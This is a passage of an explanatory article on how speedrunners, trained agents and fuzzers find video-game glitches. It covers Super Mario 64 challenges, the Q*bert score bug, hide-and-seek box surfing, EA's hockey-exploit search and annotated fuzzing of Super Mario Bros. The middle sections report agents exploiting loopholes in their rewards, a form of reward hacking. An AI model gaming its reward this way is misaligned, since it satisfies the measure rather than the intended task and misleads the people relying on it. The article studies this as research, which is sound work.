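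The Wii version removes the need for one A press in Bowser in the Fire Sea, where Mario has to climb a pole and press A to let go of it. Nearby platforms move up and down, and when the Wii shortens the numbers that describe their movement, it always rounds towards zero. Each error is tiny, but they all move the platforms towards the height of the level's centre. After about 78 hours, the platforms are high enough for Mario to bypass the pole. Players discovered this in 2018.

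Marbler shortened the wait from about eight days to 78 hours by storing upward speed. He told Kotaku that he left the console running for six hours and then let Mario touch the lava, which gave Mario enormous upward speed. Landing immediately kept that speed stored. Marbler then moved Mario to the edge of the platform using only punches and waited another 72 hours, after which Mario could pass through a wall.

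Near the end of the game, Marbler needed an enemy called a Chuckya to pick Mario up and throw him in the right direction, which normally happens once in 32 throws. He got the Chuckya to fall off a ledge, then moved far enough away that the game stopped updating it fully. This froze it in the air and let him turn it the right way, although he couldn't see it. When the game reactivates a Chuckya outside the level, it turns for 15 frames to look for a way back, and Marbler used this to delay the throw until there was a floor in front of it. His chances rose to 18 in 32.

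Nobody had yet made a tool-assisted run of the whole game without pressing A. Players accept such a run only if it also works on a real console, which is almost impossible for a long run on the Wii version. Marbler therefore had to perform the route by hand without a finished run to copy. He estimated spending 150 to 200 hours practicing and another 50 to 100 on research.

Players are still looking for ways to avoid the remaining presses. Set Side B's *PannenKoek on Reducing Whomp's Fortress' Tower to 0 A Presses* reports a method for climbing a tower without jumping, but says that collecting every star this way is "still a ways off". Other discoveries have no use so far. In 2024 Sjmhrp found that a rolling log in the level Tall, Tall Mountain can drift through a cliff, because the game stores its speed more precisely than its position and the rounding errors add up. GamesRadar+'s *Behold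 a Super Mario 64 player discovered that a 34 frame loop* reports that this takes 2.8 million repetitions of a 34-frame loop over 36 days.

### Brute force with a human target

Players also use programs to search for better inputs, but the game has too many possible inputs to try them all. When someone on the TASVideos forum asked whether brute force could produce a five-minute run, the replies were discouraging. The game uses nine buttons and a control stick with nominally 65,536 positions, which allow about 33.5 million input combinations per frame, compared with 256 on the NES. One player suggested dividing the run into events of about ten frames and using the game's logic to guide the search, but the programmer would first have to analyse the game in depth.

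Players have since done much of that analysis. They have decompiled the game, reconstructing readable source code from the finished program. *sm64 bruteforcers* is a collection of search programs based on that code. Another program, STROOP, displays the game's memory while it runs, so players can see the values a search might use as a target.

One such search program is Scattershot. On the TASVideos forum, Alyosha describes it as a bot that can optimize Super Mario 64, and RSw writes that it "absolutely rolled TASers in Whomp's Fortress". RSw gives no times, so the size of the improvement is unclear. People had already finished that level many times, so a person setting up a search there can start from a save state in an existing run, target a known star, and measure progress by frames saved. The program can then find a faster series of movements without working out what the movements are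 for.

Looking for an unknown glitch is harder, because the person setting up the search may not know where to start or what to measure. In *Making a Python-scriptable mupen64plus*, mcc describes an emulator that lets scripts read and change the game's memory, press buttons, and run code when the game reaches a chosen instruction. One aim was to automate the search for a glitch that players had seen once and could not repeat.

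### The warp in Tick Tock Clock

In 2013 the speedrunner DOTA_Teabag was playing the level Tick Tock Clock when Mario suddenly shot up to a much higher platform. Players already knew several ways to make Mario shoot upwards. According to Kill Screen, the ones in use at the time needed a ceiling that Mario can hang from, and he was usually on his way up. In DOTA_Teabag's video there was no such ceiling, and Mario was about to land. Mario can also snap up to a floor after entering a parallel universe (a copy of the level) below the real one, but Ukikipedia lists no way to reach a parallel universe from Tick Tock Clock.

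pannenkoek2012 tried to recreate the warp and failed. On 4 August 2015 he offered $1,000 to the first person who could do it, according to Guinness World Records' *Largest reward offered for a videogame glitch*. Digital Trends reports that entrants had to use an emulator, so that other players could study the recorded inputs. Six years later, Nintendo Life's *A Rogue Space Particle Could Be Responsible For This Unsolved Super Mario* (2021) reported that nobody had seen the warp again.

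The most detailed argument about the cause is on the TASVideos forum. Mitjitsu says people tried to replay all of DOTA_Teabag's inputs without success. According to Xander, pannenkoek2012 found that changing one bit, a single 0 or 1, in the number that stores Mario's height produces the same movement. Some bits in a floating-point number record its scale, so changing one of them can multiply or divide the height and instantly move Mario a long way. But Xander thinks no series of inputs can make the game change that bit in the necessary way.

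nim, who has spent a great deal of time reading the decompiled code, agrees. He says that ruling out a software cause for events like this was one of the main reasons for decompiling the game, and that people spent many hundreds of hours looking for the warp in the code. The game moves Mario up by adding his vertical speed to his height. To rise about 2,000 units in one frame, he would need a vertical speed of about 2,000, and nim says that nothing in the code could give him that speed at that moment. He therefore suspects a fault in the console or a brief electrical disturbance.

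Nintendo Life instead favours the theory, which it credits to pannenkoek2012, that a particle from space struck the console's memory. nim dismisses this as an idea from YouTube comments. He also rejects a crooked cartridge as the cause, because tilting a cartridge has different and easily recognisable effects. A player bought DOTA_Teabag's console, but tests on its processor found nothing abnormal. This makes a permanent processor fault less likely but can't rule out a momentary disturbance.

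Ramzi, another player on the forum, was not convinced. The only attempt Ramzi had seen to match the video frame by frame covered just 30 of about 300 frames. Ramzi also doubted that anyone could read the code thoroughly enough to rule out every unexpected combination of events. That doubt is reasonable, since experts who read the code of Super Mario Bros. had underestimated what its faulty enemy routine could do. The hardware explanation is still more likely, because it accounts for why the warp happened only once and because the people who knew the code best had looked specifically for another cause.

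Ramzi planned an automated search anyway. It would start from the moment before the warp and try to get Mario onto the higher platform. To measure progress, Ramzi captured 300 frames of the video and traced the edges in each one, so that a program could compare them with the emulator's output. A genetic algorithm would then favour inputs that produced similar pictures. But if a fault in the console caused the warp, this search could never find it, because an emulator doesn't imitate a failing part or a power surge.

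## What trained agents found in Q*bert, hide-and-seek and hockey

Ramzi wanted to program a search for one particular event, but most of the exploits that automated players have found appeared when researchers trained an agent to maximise a reward and it did something they hadn't planned for. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) present 26 stories of surprising behaviour from across machine learning and write that agents trained this way "routinely uncover exploits and loopholes" in their rewards. They picked the stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how elaborate a typical exploit is. Four experiments from 2018 to 2026 give a better idea, because the researchers described what the agents could see and do and what rewards they earned.

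### Nearly a million points in an Atari game

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and the level ends when every cube has changed. Several enemies get in the way, including a snake called Coily that follows the player.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on Q*bert and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a simple kind of evolutionary search from the 1970s. Each agent was a neural network that used about 1.7 million adjustable numbers to turn the picture on the screen into a joystick movement. In each round, the program made 798 copies of the current network, added random noise to each copy's numbers, and ran each copy through one game. It then averaged the 50 highest-scoring copies, giving more weight to those ranked higher, to get the network for the next round.

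The search used only the final score and didn't need to trace points back to particular moves, so a move that earned points much later still counted. Games also continued after the agent lost a life, so it could learn strategies that spanned several lives. Unlike a person, the agent saw only 84-by-84-pixel grey images and could change its action only every four frames.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks per game, each on 400 processors for ten hours. After at most two hours of training, none of the three Q*bert networks averaged more than 8,000 points. By the end, one averaged about 263,000 and the other two about 16,700 and 5,100. The best network finished the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. The cubes started to blink, the game didn't go on to the second level, and the score rose quickly to almost a million before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues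 write that this happened "for a reason unknown to us".

The trick often failed. The finished network got a low score in 22 of its 30 test games, each of which began with a short random wait. It scored nearly a million in each of the other eight, which explains the average, since those eight scores spread over 30 games come to a little over 260,000 per game. The network always responded to the same pictures in the same way, and small differences at the start determined whether those responses led to the bug.

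The ranking may explain why training didn't make the trick more reliable. The finished network hit the bug about a quarter of the time. If the 798 copies in a round did so at the same rate, roughly 200 of them would have enormous scores and compete for 50 places. A copy that triggers the bug more often is more likely to get a place, but an unreliable copy can still get one with a single lucky game.

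Another Q*bert agent found a slower way to keep scoring. It waited until an enemy was right next to it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, and the points for killing it were enough to earn back the lost life. The agent kept repeating this.

### A bug that players had seen but not used

The bug could have been in the original arcade game, in the Atari 2600 version, or only in the researchers' emulator. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade game, told BBC News that the behaviour didn't look right but that he didn't expect the arcade version to behave that way (*AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*).

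An emulator error was a real possibility. TASVideos once published a tool-assisted run of another Atari 2600 game that relied on the player's ship getting a few pixels too far into an enemy submarine. Years later, Alyosha found that the emulator had caused this glitch, which was impossible on the console.

Players soon tested the Q*bert bug on real hardware. In an AtariAge forum thread that mckafka99 (2018) started, gsampson35 reported triggering it on his own console and posted a video. He followed the agent's pattern, paused for a split second when the level ended, and then moved, which he could do only on the bottom two rows. The bug is therefore in the Atari 2600 version, and probably not in the arcade game.

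BBC News also reported that no human player was believed to have found the agent's tricks, but players on the forum remembered otherwise. FujiSkunk had triggered the bug often enough to know it was in the game and not a hardware fault. He thought it happened when he moved the joystick during the end-of-level bonus while Coily was still on the pyramid. He usually hopped off the bottom and died, and never noticed he was getting extra points. He also knew a version of the jumping trick, in which Coily follows the player off the top of the pyramid.

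People posted these memories after the news came out, so they are weak evidence on their own. But FujiSkunk described the conditions before gsampson35 reported his success, and the two accounts are consistent. Players had probably triggered the bug for years without learning how many points it could give. The agent's search compared scores after every game, so it was bound to detect a jump from a few thousand points to almost a million. Finding that jump was a real discovery, even if the agent wasn't the first to make the cubes blink.

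The Q*bert agent's run doesn't show which of its actions trigger the bug. The agent deliberately lost several lives by jumping off the pyramid before it finished the level. Players wondered whether the bug works only on the last life, but FujiSkunk doubted it.

In 2020 ChildOfCv suggested a cause in another AtariAge thread, which LS650 (2018) had started. When a level ends, a timer counts down the bonus. This timer is stored in memory directly after a list of the horizontal positions of objects on the pyramid. If the level ends at the wrong moment in Coily's animation, he moves two cubes instead of one, which can put him in a row below the bottom of the pyramid. The list has no entry for that row, so the game keeps writing his position into the timer. The timer never reaches zero, so the level never ends. This fault would resemble the one in Super Mario Bros., where the enemy routine writes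 past the end of its list. ChildOfCv hadn't tested the theory, but it would explain why Coily disappears from the screen while the bug lasts.

### Seekers that surfed on boxes

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI had agents play hide-and-seek in a physics simulation against opponents that were also learning. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers among walls, boxes and two ramps. Each game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers can't move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earn a point when all of them are out of sight and lose a point when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers' reward is the reverse. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, but they earn nothing directly for handling objects.

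The two teams went through a series of strategies, each of which answered the one before:

| Games played in training, roughly | New strategy |
|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers push a ramp against the shelter and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
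| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. But a seeker learned to drag a box next to a locked ramp, walk up the ramp onto the box, and "surf" to the shelter, where it jumped in. Surfing works because an agent can apply a force to itself even when it is not touching the ground, and if it is holding the box it stands on, the box moves with it. Baker and colleagues include surfing among the cases where agents exploited small inaccuracies in the game. In other cases, agents exploited errors in the physics simulation, or hiders ran out of the play area behind boxes.

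Surfing takes several steps, and a seeker gets no reward for fetching a box and dragging it to a ramp until it reaches a hider. But the agents had already learned most of these steps for other reasons. Seekers had learned to climb ramps to get into shelters, and hiders had learned to drag boxes to build them. Because both teams used the same neural network, the seekers may have benefited from what the hiders learned. Agents with separate networks also learned to surf, but they needed more games.

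Even with this head start, the agents took about 270 million games to get from locking ramps to surfing, compared with 10 million to get from using ramps to locking them. At 240 steps per game, they trained for about 91 billion steps before surfing first appeared. The agents were also trained with the help of a second network, which estimated how well each situation would turn out and received information about every object, including those hidden behind walls. Without that information and with the same amount of computing, the agents never got beyond using ramps.

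Baker and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for reaching unusual situations, without any opponents. The agents moved the boxes around a lot when the reward depended only on the boxes' positions, but much less when it also depended on their rotation and speed. As with Go-Explore's small grey pictures, researchers had to decide in advance which differences mattered.

In a variant of the game, agents found a loophole with a longer wait before the reward. The hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food, and Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes during the 100-step preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move. The hiders benefited only afterwards, when the trapped seekers couldn't collect food. Agents can evidently learn a preparation that brings no reward at first, at least when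 the reward comes later in the same short game.

### A wall that agents could walk through

Researchers planted the bug behind the simplest of the four exploits. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) studied whether trained agents could help test games at Electronic Arts (EA). They left one wall in a small test level without a collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid, so the wall looked normal but a character could walk through it.

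Game companies often test levels with scripted characters that follow a prepared map of walkable paths. In this level, the scripted character never used the shortcut through the wall, because its map led around it. The trained agent had no map, but earned a reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away. Early in training it wandered all over the level, and by the end it was walking straight through the wall. It needed about 88 million frames to reach 80% of the maximum reward, compared with almost 300 million in a level where it had to jump and climb.

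The same method found places where players get stuck. Bergdahl and colleagues put five such traps into the level, and marking where the agents were when their time ran out revealed all five.

The agent had an advantage over the script because it had no information about how people were supposed to play the level. But the reward also led it directly to the bug. If the goal is behind a wall, an agent rewarded for each step towards the goal will keep bumping into that wall, and will find a missing collision mesh on first contact. The experiment shows that agents can find this kind of fault without instructions, but it is little evidence that they can find faults that require moving away from the goal first.

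### Why an agent settles on one exploit

A games company wants a list of exploits, but an ordinary agent usually finds only one. Fuchs and colleagues, also at EA, ran into this problem with NHL 26. Human testers had been looking for unfair ways to beat the computer-controlled goalie and had to check again whenever the developers changed the game. The researchers wanted agents to do some of that work.

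The agent controlled a single attacker against the goalie, using the same sticks and buttons that people use. It could act only every five frames, and the program smoothed its stick movements so that it couldn't move or react faster than a person. Its inputs were the position, speed and direction of the puck, the net and the goalie, as well as its own last eight actions. It received a reward for each goal, and smaller ones for getting the puck closer to the net and for taking shots the game rated as promising.

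Fuchs and colleagues trained 20 agents separately, each from a different random start. Training took between 16 minutes and two and a half hours per agent. Nine agents ended up with a snapshot from the left side of the goal and eleven with a backhand shot from the right. None ended up with any of the other ways to score.

The reward favours settling on a single shot. If one shot scores in 90% of attempts and another in 60%, an agent that alternates between them scores in 75%, so it does better by dropping the weaker shot completely. The weaker shot may still be an exploit that the developers need to fix, but the agent has no reason to keep using it. A better optimizer would settle on the best shot even more consistently. The split between nine and eleven suggests that the two favourite shots were about equally good and that the choice between them was random.

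An agent can also settle on a strategy that isn't the best. Once a behaviour earns reward, training makes it more common, and the agent practises other behaviours less. Most of the agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on Seaquest, a submarine game, dived to the bottom and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen. This scored much higher than random play, and small changes to the network didn't produce a better strategy. The hockey agents' training method encouraged them to keep trying different actions, but they still ended up with just two shots.

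### Changing the reward after each exploit

The EA method, Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID), trains one agent after another and stops rewarding exploits that earlier agents have found. The first agent trains normally until it scores in 90% of its attempts or stops improving. The program then records the agent's average shooting position and most common type of shot over its next 100 goals, and adds this pair to a list. The next agent starts from scratch and gets no reward for a strategy already on the list, so it has to find another way to score.

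As a formula, if z is a strategy and r(z) the ordinary reward, the agent in round i receives

rᵢ(z) = r(z) if z is new, and 0 otherwise.

A strategy is new if it differs from every entry on the list, either by using a different type of shot or by shooting from a spot more than two metres from that entry's. Fuchs and colleagues chose this rule with the game's developers, and testers can change the distance without knowing anything about machine learning. Testers can also add known strategies to the list before the first round. If an agent scores in fewer than 10% of its attempts after training, the program leaves its strategy off the list, because a later agent might do better with the same shot.

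One experiment ran for 30 rounds and took 48 hours on a single computer, and another ran for 10 rounds and took 14 hours. In both, the first ten rounds produced the two shots that the ordinary agents preferred and eight others. In the longer experiment, 19 of the 30 agents passed the 10% mark. The rule applies only to the shot, but the agents' movements before it also varied. Two agents shot from almost the same place but approached it from opposite sides, because one used a backhand and the other a snapshot.

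When Fuchs and colleagues first showed their results to the development team, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. The agents had played an outdated version of the game in which these exploits hadn't been fixed yet. The matches show that the agents found some strategies that experts considered exploits. The researchers don't say how many exploits the testers had found in total, so the proportion that RAID missed is unknown. They also don't say which six strategies matched, to avoid helping players cheat.

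The rule for deciding whether a strategy was new had two problems. Some agents scored without shooting, which the researchers hadn't planned for. Their program recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot, so at first it missed these goals. Another agent shot from one of two places depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were more than two metres from the average position, so later agents could still earn rewards for copying them.

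The two experiments also found somewhat different strategies, so if a developer tries to fix an exploit and RAID doesn't find it again, the exploit may still be there. A person has to try it by hand. People also have to decide whether a strategy is an exploit or just good hockey.

### How deep these exploits are

The four exploits differ in length, precision, dependence on hidden values and delay:

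| Exploit | Length | Precision | Hidden values | Delay before the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless points in the Atari game | One level, then hopping around | A split-second pause, with Coily in the right place | Probably a timer that an enemy's position overwrites | Short, with ordinary points on the way |
| Box surfing | Several steps within one short game | Moderate | None that matter | Until the seeker sees a hider |
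| Missing wall | A short walk | Almost none | The missing mesh, which shows on contact | None |
| Hockey shots | One attack on the goal | Moderate, since the agent acts every five frames | The goalie's program, which shows in its movements | Short, with smaller rewards on the way |

These exploits are all close to a reward. The agent in the test level earned reward with every step towards the wall, and the hockey agents earned it for moving the puck forward. Box surfing comes closest to an exception, since a seeker has to do several things before they lead to a reward. But the whole exploit fits into the 144 steps after the seekers are released, and most of its parts had already been useful.

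The Q*bert bug is harder to classify. If ChildOfCv is right, it depends on a timer that the screen doesn't show, which would make it a deep glitch in that respect. But the agent could trigger it without any information about the timer, just by finishing a level, as any good player does, and continuing to move. The score then rose so fast that the search could pick out the behaviour from the score alone. The Minus World set-up in Super Mario Bros. also depends on hidden values, but it produces no such rise in score to guide a search.

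The claim that trained agents find exploits that are easy to repeat is less accurate. The wall was open every time, but the best Q*bert network triggered its bug in only eight of 30 games. Its average score was still almost 16 times that of the next best network, because a large enough reward can make up for a low success rate. Reliability matters more when every success is worth the same, as in hockey, where the researchers also required it by discarding strategies that scored in fewer than 10% of attempts.

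RAID offers some evidence on whether agents would find deeper exploits if the easy ones stopped earning reward. As the list grew, the agents mostly got worse at scoring. Only three of the last 11 passed the 10% mark, and Fuchs and colleagues stopped because further rounds seemed unlikely to find much. But the test was limited, because each agent's training ended after 50,000 steps without improvement, and a long, unusual preparation that ended in a familiar shot would have earned no reward.

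Training gives an agent no reason to repeat a glitch that earns no points, so researchers will probably never hear of it. These experiments therefore can't show how often agents stumble on the first half of a deep glitch. An agent that accidentally wrote a useful byte into memory would have kept playing, as FujiSkunk did after seeing the colours change but not noticing the points. Unlike FujiSkunk, it wouldn't have remembered what it saw.

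## Fuzzers playing Super Mario Bros.

Unlike an agent in training, a fuzzer can save a useful input it happens upon even if that input earns no points, as long as it makes the program do something new. In principle, the fuzzer could keep the first half of a deep glitch until a random change supplies the second half. Whether this happens depends on how the fuzzer is set up to detect new behavior.

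Most modern fuzzers use code coverage, a record of which parts of a program an input has made it run. Before the test, the fuzzer's tools add markers to the program to record each step from one piece of code to the next. If an input causes a step that no earlier input caused, the fuzzer queues it for further alteration. This suits a program that reads image files, because a better-formed file usually makes the program run code that a worse one doesn't. It suits a game less well, because a game runs largely the same code on every frame.

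### The same code at the start and beside the goal

*AIJon* (Vadayath, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a maze program of about a dozen lines. The program stores the player's position as two numbers, x and y, and reads one letter at a time. The letters w and s change y by one, and a and d change x. If the new square contains the goal, the program calls a function named Bug, which the fuzzer has to reach. If the new square is a wall, the program puts the player back.

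Trying all four letters and hitting a wall once runs all the code except the call to Bug. After that, an input that ends one step from the goal runs the same code as one that ends beside the start, so the fuzzer adds neither to its queue. If the shortest way through the maze takes 20 moves, the fuzzer has to guess among 4²⁰ sequences, or about 1.1 trillion.

In *IJON*, Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues (2020) proposed that a person who understands the program should add annotations specifying which internal values the fuzzer should track. An annotation is usually a single line, according to *IJON SPACE EXPLORER*, the page with their code. In the maze, the line combines x and y into one number and reports it to the fuzzer, which treats each new number as new coverage. The fuzzer therefore queues the first input to reach each square and can extend it from there. A maze with 100 open squares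 produces at most 100 such inputs, and each square allows only four possible moves.

Other annotations reward an input for increasing or decreasing a value, or for bringing it closer to a target. These could reward inputs that bring the fireballs' positions closer to 129 and 170, the two numbers required for the exploit in The Lost Levels, but whoever chose those targets would already have to understand the exploit and so wouldn't need to search for it.

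An annotation that reports every new value of every byte in memory would require less knowledge of the game. It might have detected the first overflow in The Lost Levels, when the game writes a number to an unused byte that is normally zero. But it would also report each new timer and animation value. With 2,048 bytes and 256 possible values each, the fuzzer could save up to 524,288 inputs, most of them for reasons unrelated to any glitch. It would still miss new combinations of values it had already seen individually.

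Mario's position is a good value to watch for finishing a level of Super Mario Bros., because the levels mostly run from left to right. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, describes the victory screen as a small plot of land at the end of a "mostly-linear world". The widely used fuzzer AFL completed levels much faster with annotations for the game than without them.

### Progress inferred from memory

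Murphy's 2013 program, which got stuck at a ledge with four coins, was a forerunner of this approach, except that nobody specified which memory values it should track. One part, learnfun, chose the values from a short recording of Murphy's play, and the other, playfun, searched for inputs that would raise them.

A single memory value is often not enough to measure progress. When Mario goes from level 1-4 to level 2-1, the level number falls although he has advanced. learnfun therefore looked for ordered lists of memory locations, such as the world number followed by the level number. It compared two moments in the game at the first location on the list where their values differed, and counted the moment with the larger value as further along. By this rule, 2-1 comes after 1-4 because its world number is larger. A list was valid for part of the recording if no frame in that part ranked lower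 than the one before it.

learnfun built each list by adding one location at a time, choosing at random among those that kept the list valid and settled at least one comparison. It made many lists from different parts of the recording. Some turned out to consist largely of timers, so learnfun gave more weight to a list if it ranked the end of the whole recording far above the beginning.

This weighting had kept Mario at the ledge. Murphy had let playfun run for about a thousand hours of processor time with generous settings, and Mario still hadn't got past it. While writing his paper, Murphy noticed a mistake in the formula for the weights. After he corrected it, Mario took the coins, jumped back down almost immediately and finished the level on the first try. Mario then jumped into the first pit in 1-3.

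playfun also exploited glitches. In one scene, Mario bounces off a Goomba and rises into the feet of another. The game counts any contact while Mario is moving downwards as a stomp, even if the enemy is above him. Mario had just passed the top of his jump, so he bounced off the second Goomba as well and reached a platform that had been too high for him.

Another glitch sometimes lets the screen scroll slightly without Mario getting any further. These small scrolls raised some of the values on learnfun's lists, which helped keep Mario in the dead end. A program that measures progress by values in memory will exploit a glitch that raises those values, whether or not it helps finish the game.

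playfun was also slow. It took about an hour to produce 16 seconds of play on a fast desktop computer. It finished 1-1 every time and 1-2 in each of about three attempts with the final version, but had only limited success in 1-3.

### One frame inside a wall

The fuzzers' best-documented glitch is the wall jump, which Forward and colleagues trace to the order of the game's checks:

| Frame | Where Mario is | What happens if the player presses jump |
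|---|---|---|
| Before contact | In the air, moving towards the wall | The game finds nothing under his foot, so he can't jump |
| Contact | Slightly inside the wall, with a foot caught on a brick | The game finds the brick and starts a jump, then pushes him out of the wall |
| After contact | Outside the wall again | The game finds nothing under his foot, so he can't jump |

A fuzzer doesn't need to understand this, because it only has to try a jump on the right frame for the annotation to register that Mario has reached a new position. The fuzzer in the IJON experiments occasionally used wall jumps to escape from pits, but it never finished level 2-1, which Aschermann and colleagues thought might be impossible.

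Ordinary players finish 2-1 without any glitch, so something in the experiment must have blocked the usual route. *Nyx-Net* (Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues, 2021) reports solving the level with a wall jump but doesn't explain what the obstacle was. This resembles the A Button Challenge, in which players looked for strange ways up because they had given up the normal one. In 2-1, inputs without the glitch presumably stopped at the same obstacle, so a wall jump that got past it would have stood out immediately.

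### What snapshots change

Nyx-Net mainly tests network software, which often has to exchange many messages before anything interesting happens. An ordinary fuzzer starts each test from the beginning, so if an input has 120 steps and the fuzzer is changing only the last 20, it repeats the first 100 every time. Nyx-Net can run the first 100 steps once, take a snapshot of the whole machine, and try tens or hundreds of different endings from there, so each test takes 20 steps instead of 120.

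A snapshot does the same job as the save state that a TAS maker places in front of a difficult jump. The TAS maker chooses the place by judgement, whereas Nyx-Net follows a fixed rule. Schumilo and colleagues compared three rules:

- Without incremental snapshots, every test starts at the beginning of the level.
- The balanced rule starts at the beginning in 4% of cases. Otherwise it picks a random point, half of the time from the whole input and half of the time from its second half.
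- The aggressive rule starts at the end of the input. After 50 tests that find nothing new, it moves the snapshot one step earlier, and when it reaches the beginning it goes back to the end.

They ran each version three times on 31 levels and measured how long it took to solve each one. These are some of the median times, in hours, minutes and seconds:

| Level | IJON | Nyx-Net without incremental snapshots | Nyx-Net, balanced | Nyx-Net, aggressive |
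|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 0:46:35 | 0:17:53 | 0:07:36 | 0:04:21 |
| 2-1 | Not solved | 11:21:19 (one run of three) | 3:12:49 (one run of three) | Not solved |
| 2-3 | 1:47:13 | 0:34:42 | 0:08:27 | 0:03:36 |
| 7-4 | 0:52:48 | 0:09:41 | 0:04:38 | 0:07:08 |
| 8-1 | 11:10:34 (two runs of three) | 3:57:19 | 1:24:57 | 0:49:27 |

The aggressive rule was the fastest on 26 of the 30 levels other than 2-1, and on average 11 times as fast as IJON. Murphy had expected his program to fail on 7-4 because the level requires solving a puzzle as well as running to the right, but every version of the fuzzer solved it. With 52 processor cores working in parallel, Nyx-Net found a way through 1-1 in less than the 26 seconds a speedrunner needs to play it, partly because the game ran without drawing graphics or keeping to the usual 60 frames a second.

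The results for 2-1 are much weaker. Nyx-Net found the wall-jump glitch and used it to finish the level in only two of nine runs, one each for two of its three configurations. Schumilo and colleagues write that Nyx-Net "routinely" solves the level this way, but it did not do so reliably in these runs.

The rule that was fastest on almost every other level never solved 2-1. This may be because a snapshot near the end of an input fixes everything before it. If Mario approaches the wall at the wrong height or speed, no change to the last few steps will help, and the fuzzer has to go back further. Schumilo and colleagues mention this disadvantage of late snapshots in general. But with only three runs per rule, the difference between one success and none could easily be chance.

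The wall jump in 2-1 is deep in one respect, because Mario has to jump on an exact frame. The effect is almost immediate, and it changes Mario's position, which the annotation already tracks. Snapshots let the fuzzer make more attempts in front of the wall, but they don't change how progress is measured. They would be less useful for a glitch whose preparation doesn't put Mario in an unusual position.

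### The original game or a rewritten one

Murphy's program played the original cartridge game in an emulator. The IJON and Nyx-Net experiments almost certainly used a version rewritten in C or C++. Annotations of this kind go into a program's source code before it is turned into an executable, and Vadayath and colleagues treat the game as C or C++ code in their instructions to their language model. The original is about 8,000 lines of assembly, a much lower-level language close to the processor's own instructions.

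Rewriting the game in C probably makes little difference to the wall jump, which comes from the order of the game's rules and survives if the C version keeps that order. But ACE in the same game depends on the instructions of the console's processor, and a C version running directly on a modern computer uses different ones. These fuzzers could not have found that exploit in this version, however long they ran.

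Fuzzers can also work with an emulator. Antithesis reports that its system sometimes clips through walls in Super Mario Bros. and has reached the Minus World. The company ran the system with the same settings on a modified copy of the game with extremely difficult levels, where the system found a bug but got stuck at the end. The use of a modified copy suggests that the system was playing the cartridge program and not a version in C.

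This is the company's own account of its product, but it is evidence against the idea that automated players always miss such glitches. Reaching the Minus World requires more than one unusual jump. But the glitch was famous long before Antithesis tried to reach it, so the company knew what to look for in the results. A fuzzer that reached an unknown glitch of the same kind would have saved the input, but someone would still have had to notice that input among all the others.

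### Annotations written by a language model

Writing annotations requires a person who knows the program well, so for years nobody tested them on a large scale. Vadayath and colleagues replaced this person with a language model. As a preliminary test, they pasted the code of Super Mario Bros. into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They compared its annotations with those from IJON on 28 levels, with three eight-hour runs per level.

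The fuzzer solved 18 of the 28 levels with either set of annotations, though 2-1 was not among them. For each of the 18, Vadayath and colleagues divided the median time with the model's annotations by the median time with the human ones. The geometric mean of these ratios, an average in which ratios of 2 and 1/2 cancel out, was 0.96, so the fuzzer took about 4% less time on average with the model's annotations.

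Results varied widely by level. With the model's annotations, the fuzzer took about a third as long as with the human annotations in 3-2, but more than four times as long in 5-1. Each set was faster on nine levels. In 8-2, the human annotations led to a solution in two of three runs and the model's in one. With so few runs, a difference of 4% means little, but the two sets seem comparable.

The model had a lot of help from its prompt, which included the name of the IJON paper, the fact that a level ends at its rightmost point, and a request for variables that would help the fuzzer recognise Mario's position. The model had to find those variables in the code, but it didn't have to work out what counts as progress in the game.

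The main experiment used Magma, a collection of nine real C and C++ programs with 138 added faults modelled on real ones. AFL++, a newer version of AFL, reached 72 of these faults within 24 hours, meaning that it ran the code containing them. To trigger a fault, the input also has to give the program the values that make something go wrong, much as Mario has to touch the wall and jump on the right frame. Vadayath and colleagues used their system, AIJon, to write annotations for the 72 faults, then measured how long the fuzzer took to get from reaching a fault to triggering it.

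AFL++ without annotations triggered 38 faults in ten 24-hour runs. AIJon triggered 34 of the same faults, 16 of them faster than AFL++ and 18 more slowly. The researchers had expected the annotations to help. Conditions were favourable, because they knew where the faults were and placed the annotations right beside them.

Poor annotations from the language model don't seem to be the cause. Vadayath and colleagues wrote a second set by hand, and AFL++ with those annotations triggered 37 faults, including two that plain AFL++ had missed. It missed three that plain AFL++ had found, and it was faster on only 14 of the 35 that both triggered.

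They attribute the results to misdirected effort. A fuzzer can run only so many tests in 24 hours. An annotation makes the fuzzer save more inputs that reach one part of the program. The fuzzer creates new inputs by altering saved ones, so it then runs more tests on that part and fewer on the rest. In the runs with human annotations, the fuzzer reached a fault called XML003 about 400,000 times but never triggered it, while AFL++ without annotations reached it almost 7 million times and did trigger it. The annotated fuzzer had spent its effort on another fault in the same program.

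The fuzzer also keeps returning to faults it has already found. It had reached TIF012 about 4 million times when it triggered the fault, and almost 64 million times by the end of the day. In another program, the annotations led the fuzzer to reach a fault called SSL016 more than a billion times, compared with 18 million without them, but no version is listed as having triggered it. With the annotations, the fuzzer reached SSL009 about half as often and took hours longer to trigger it.

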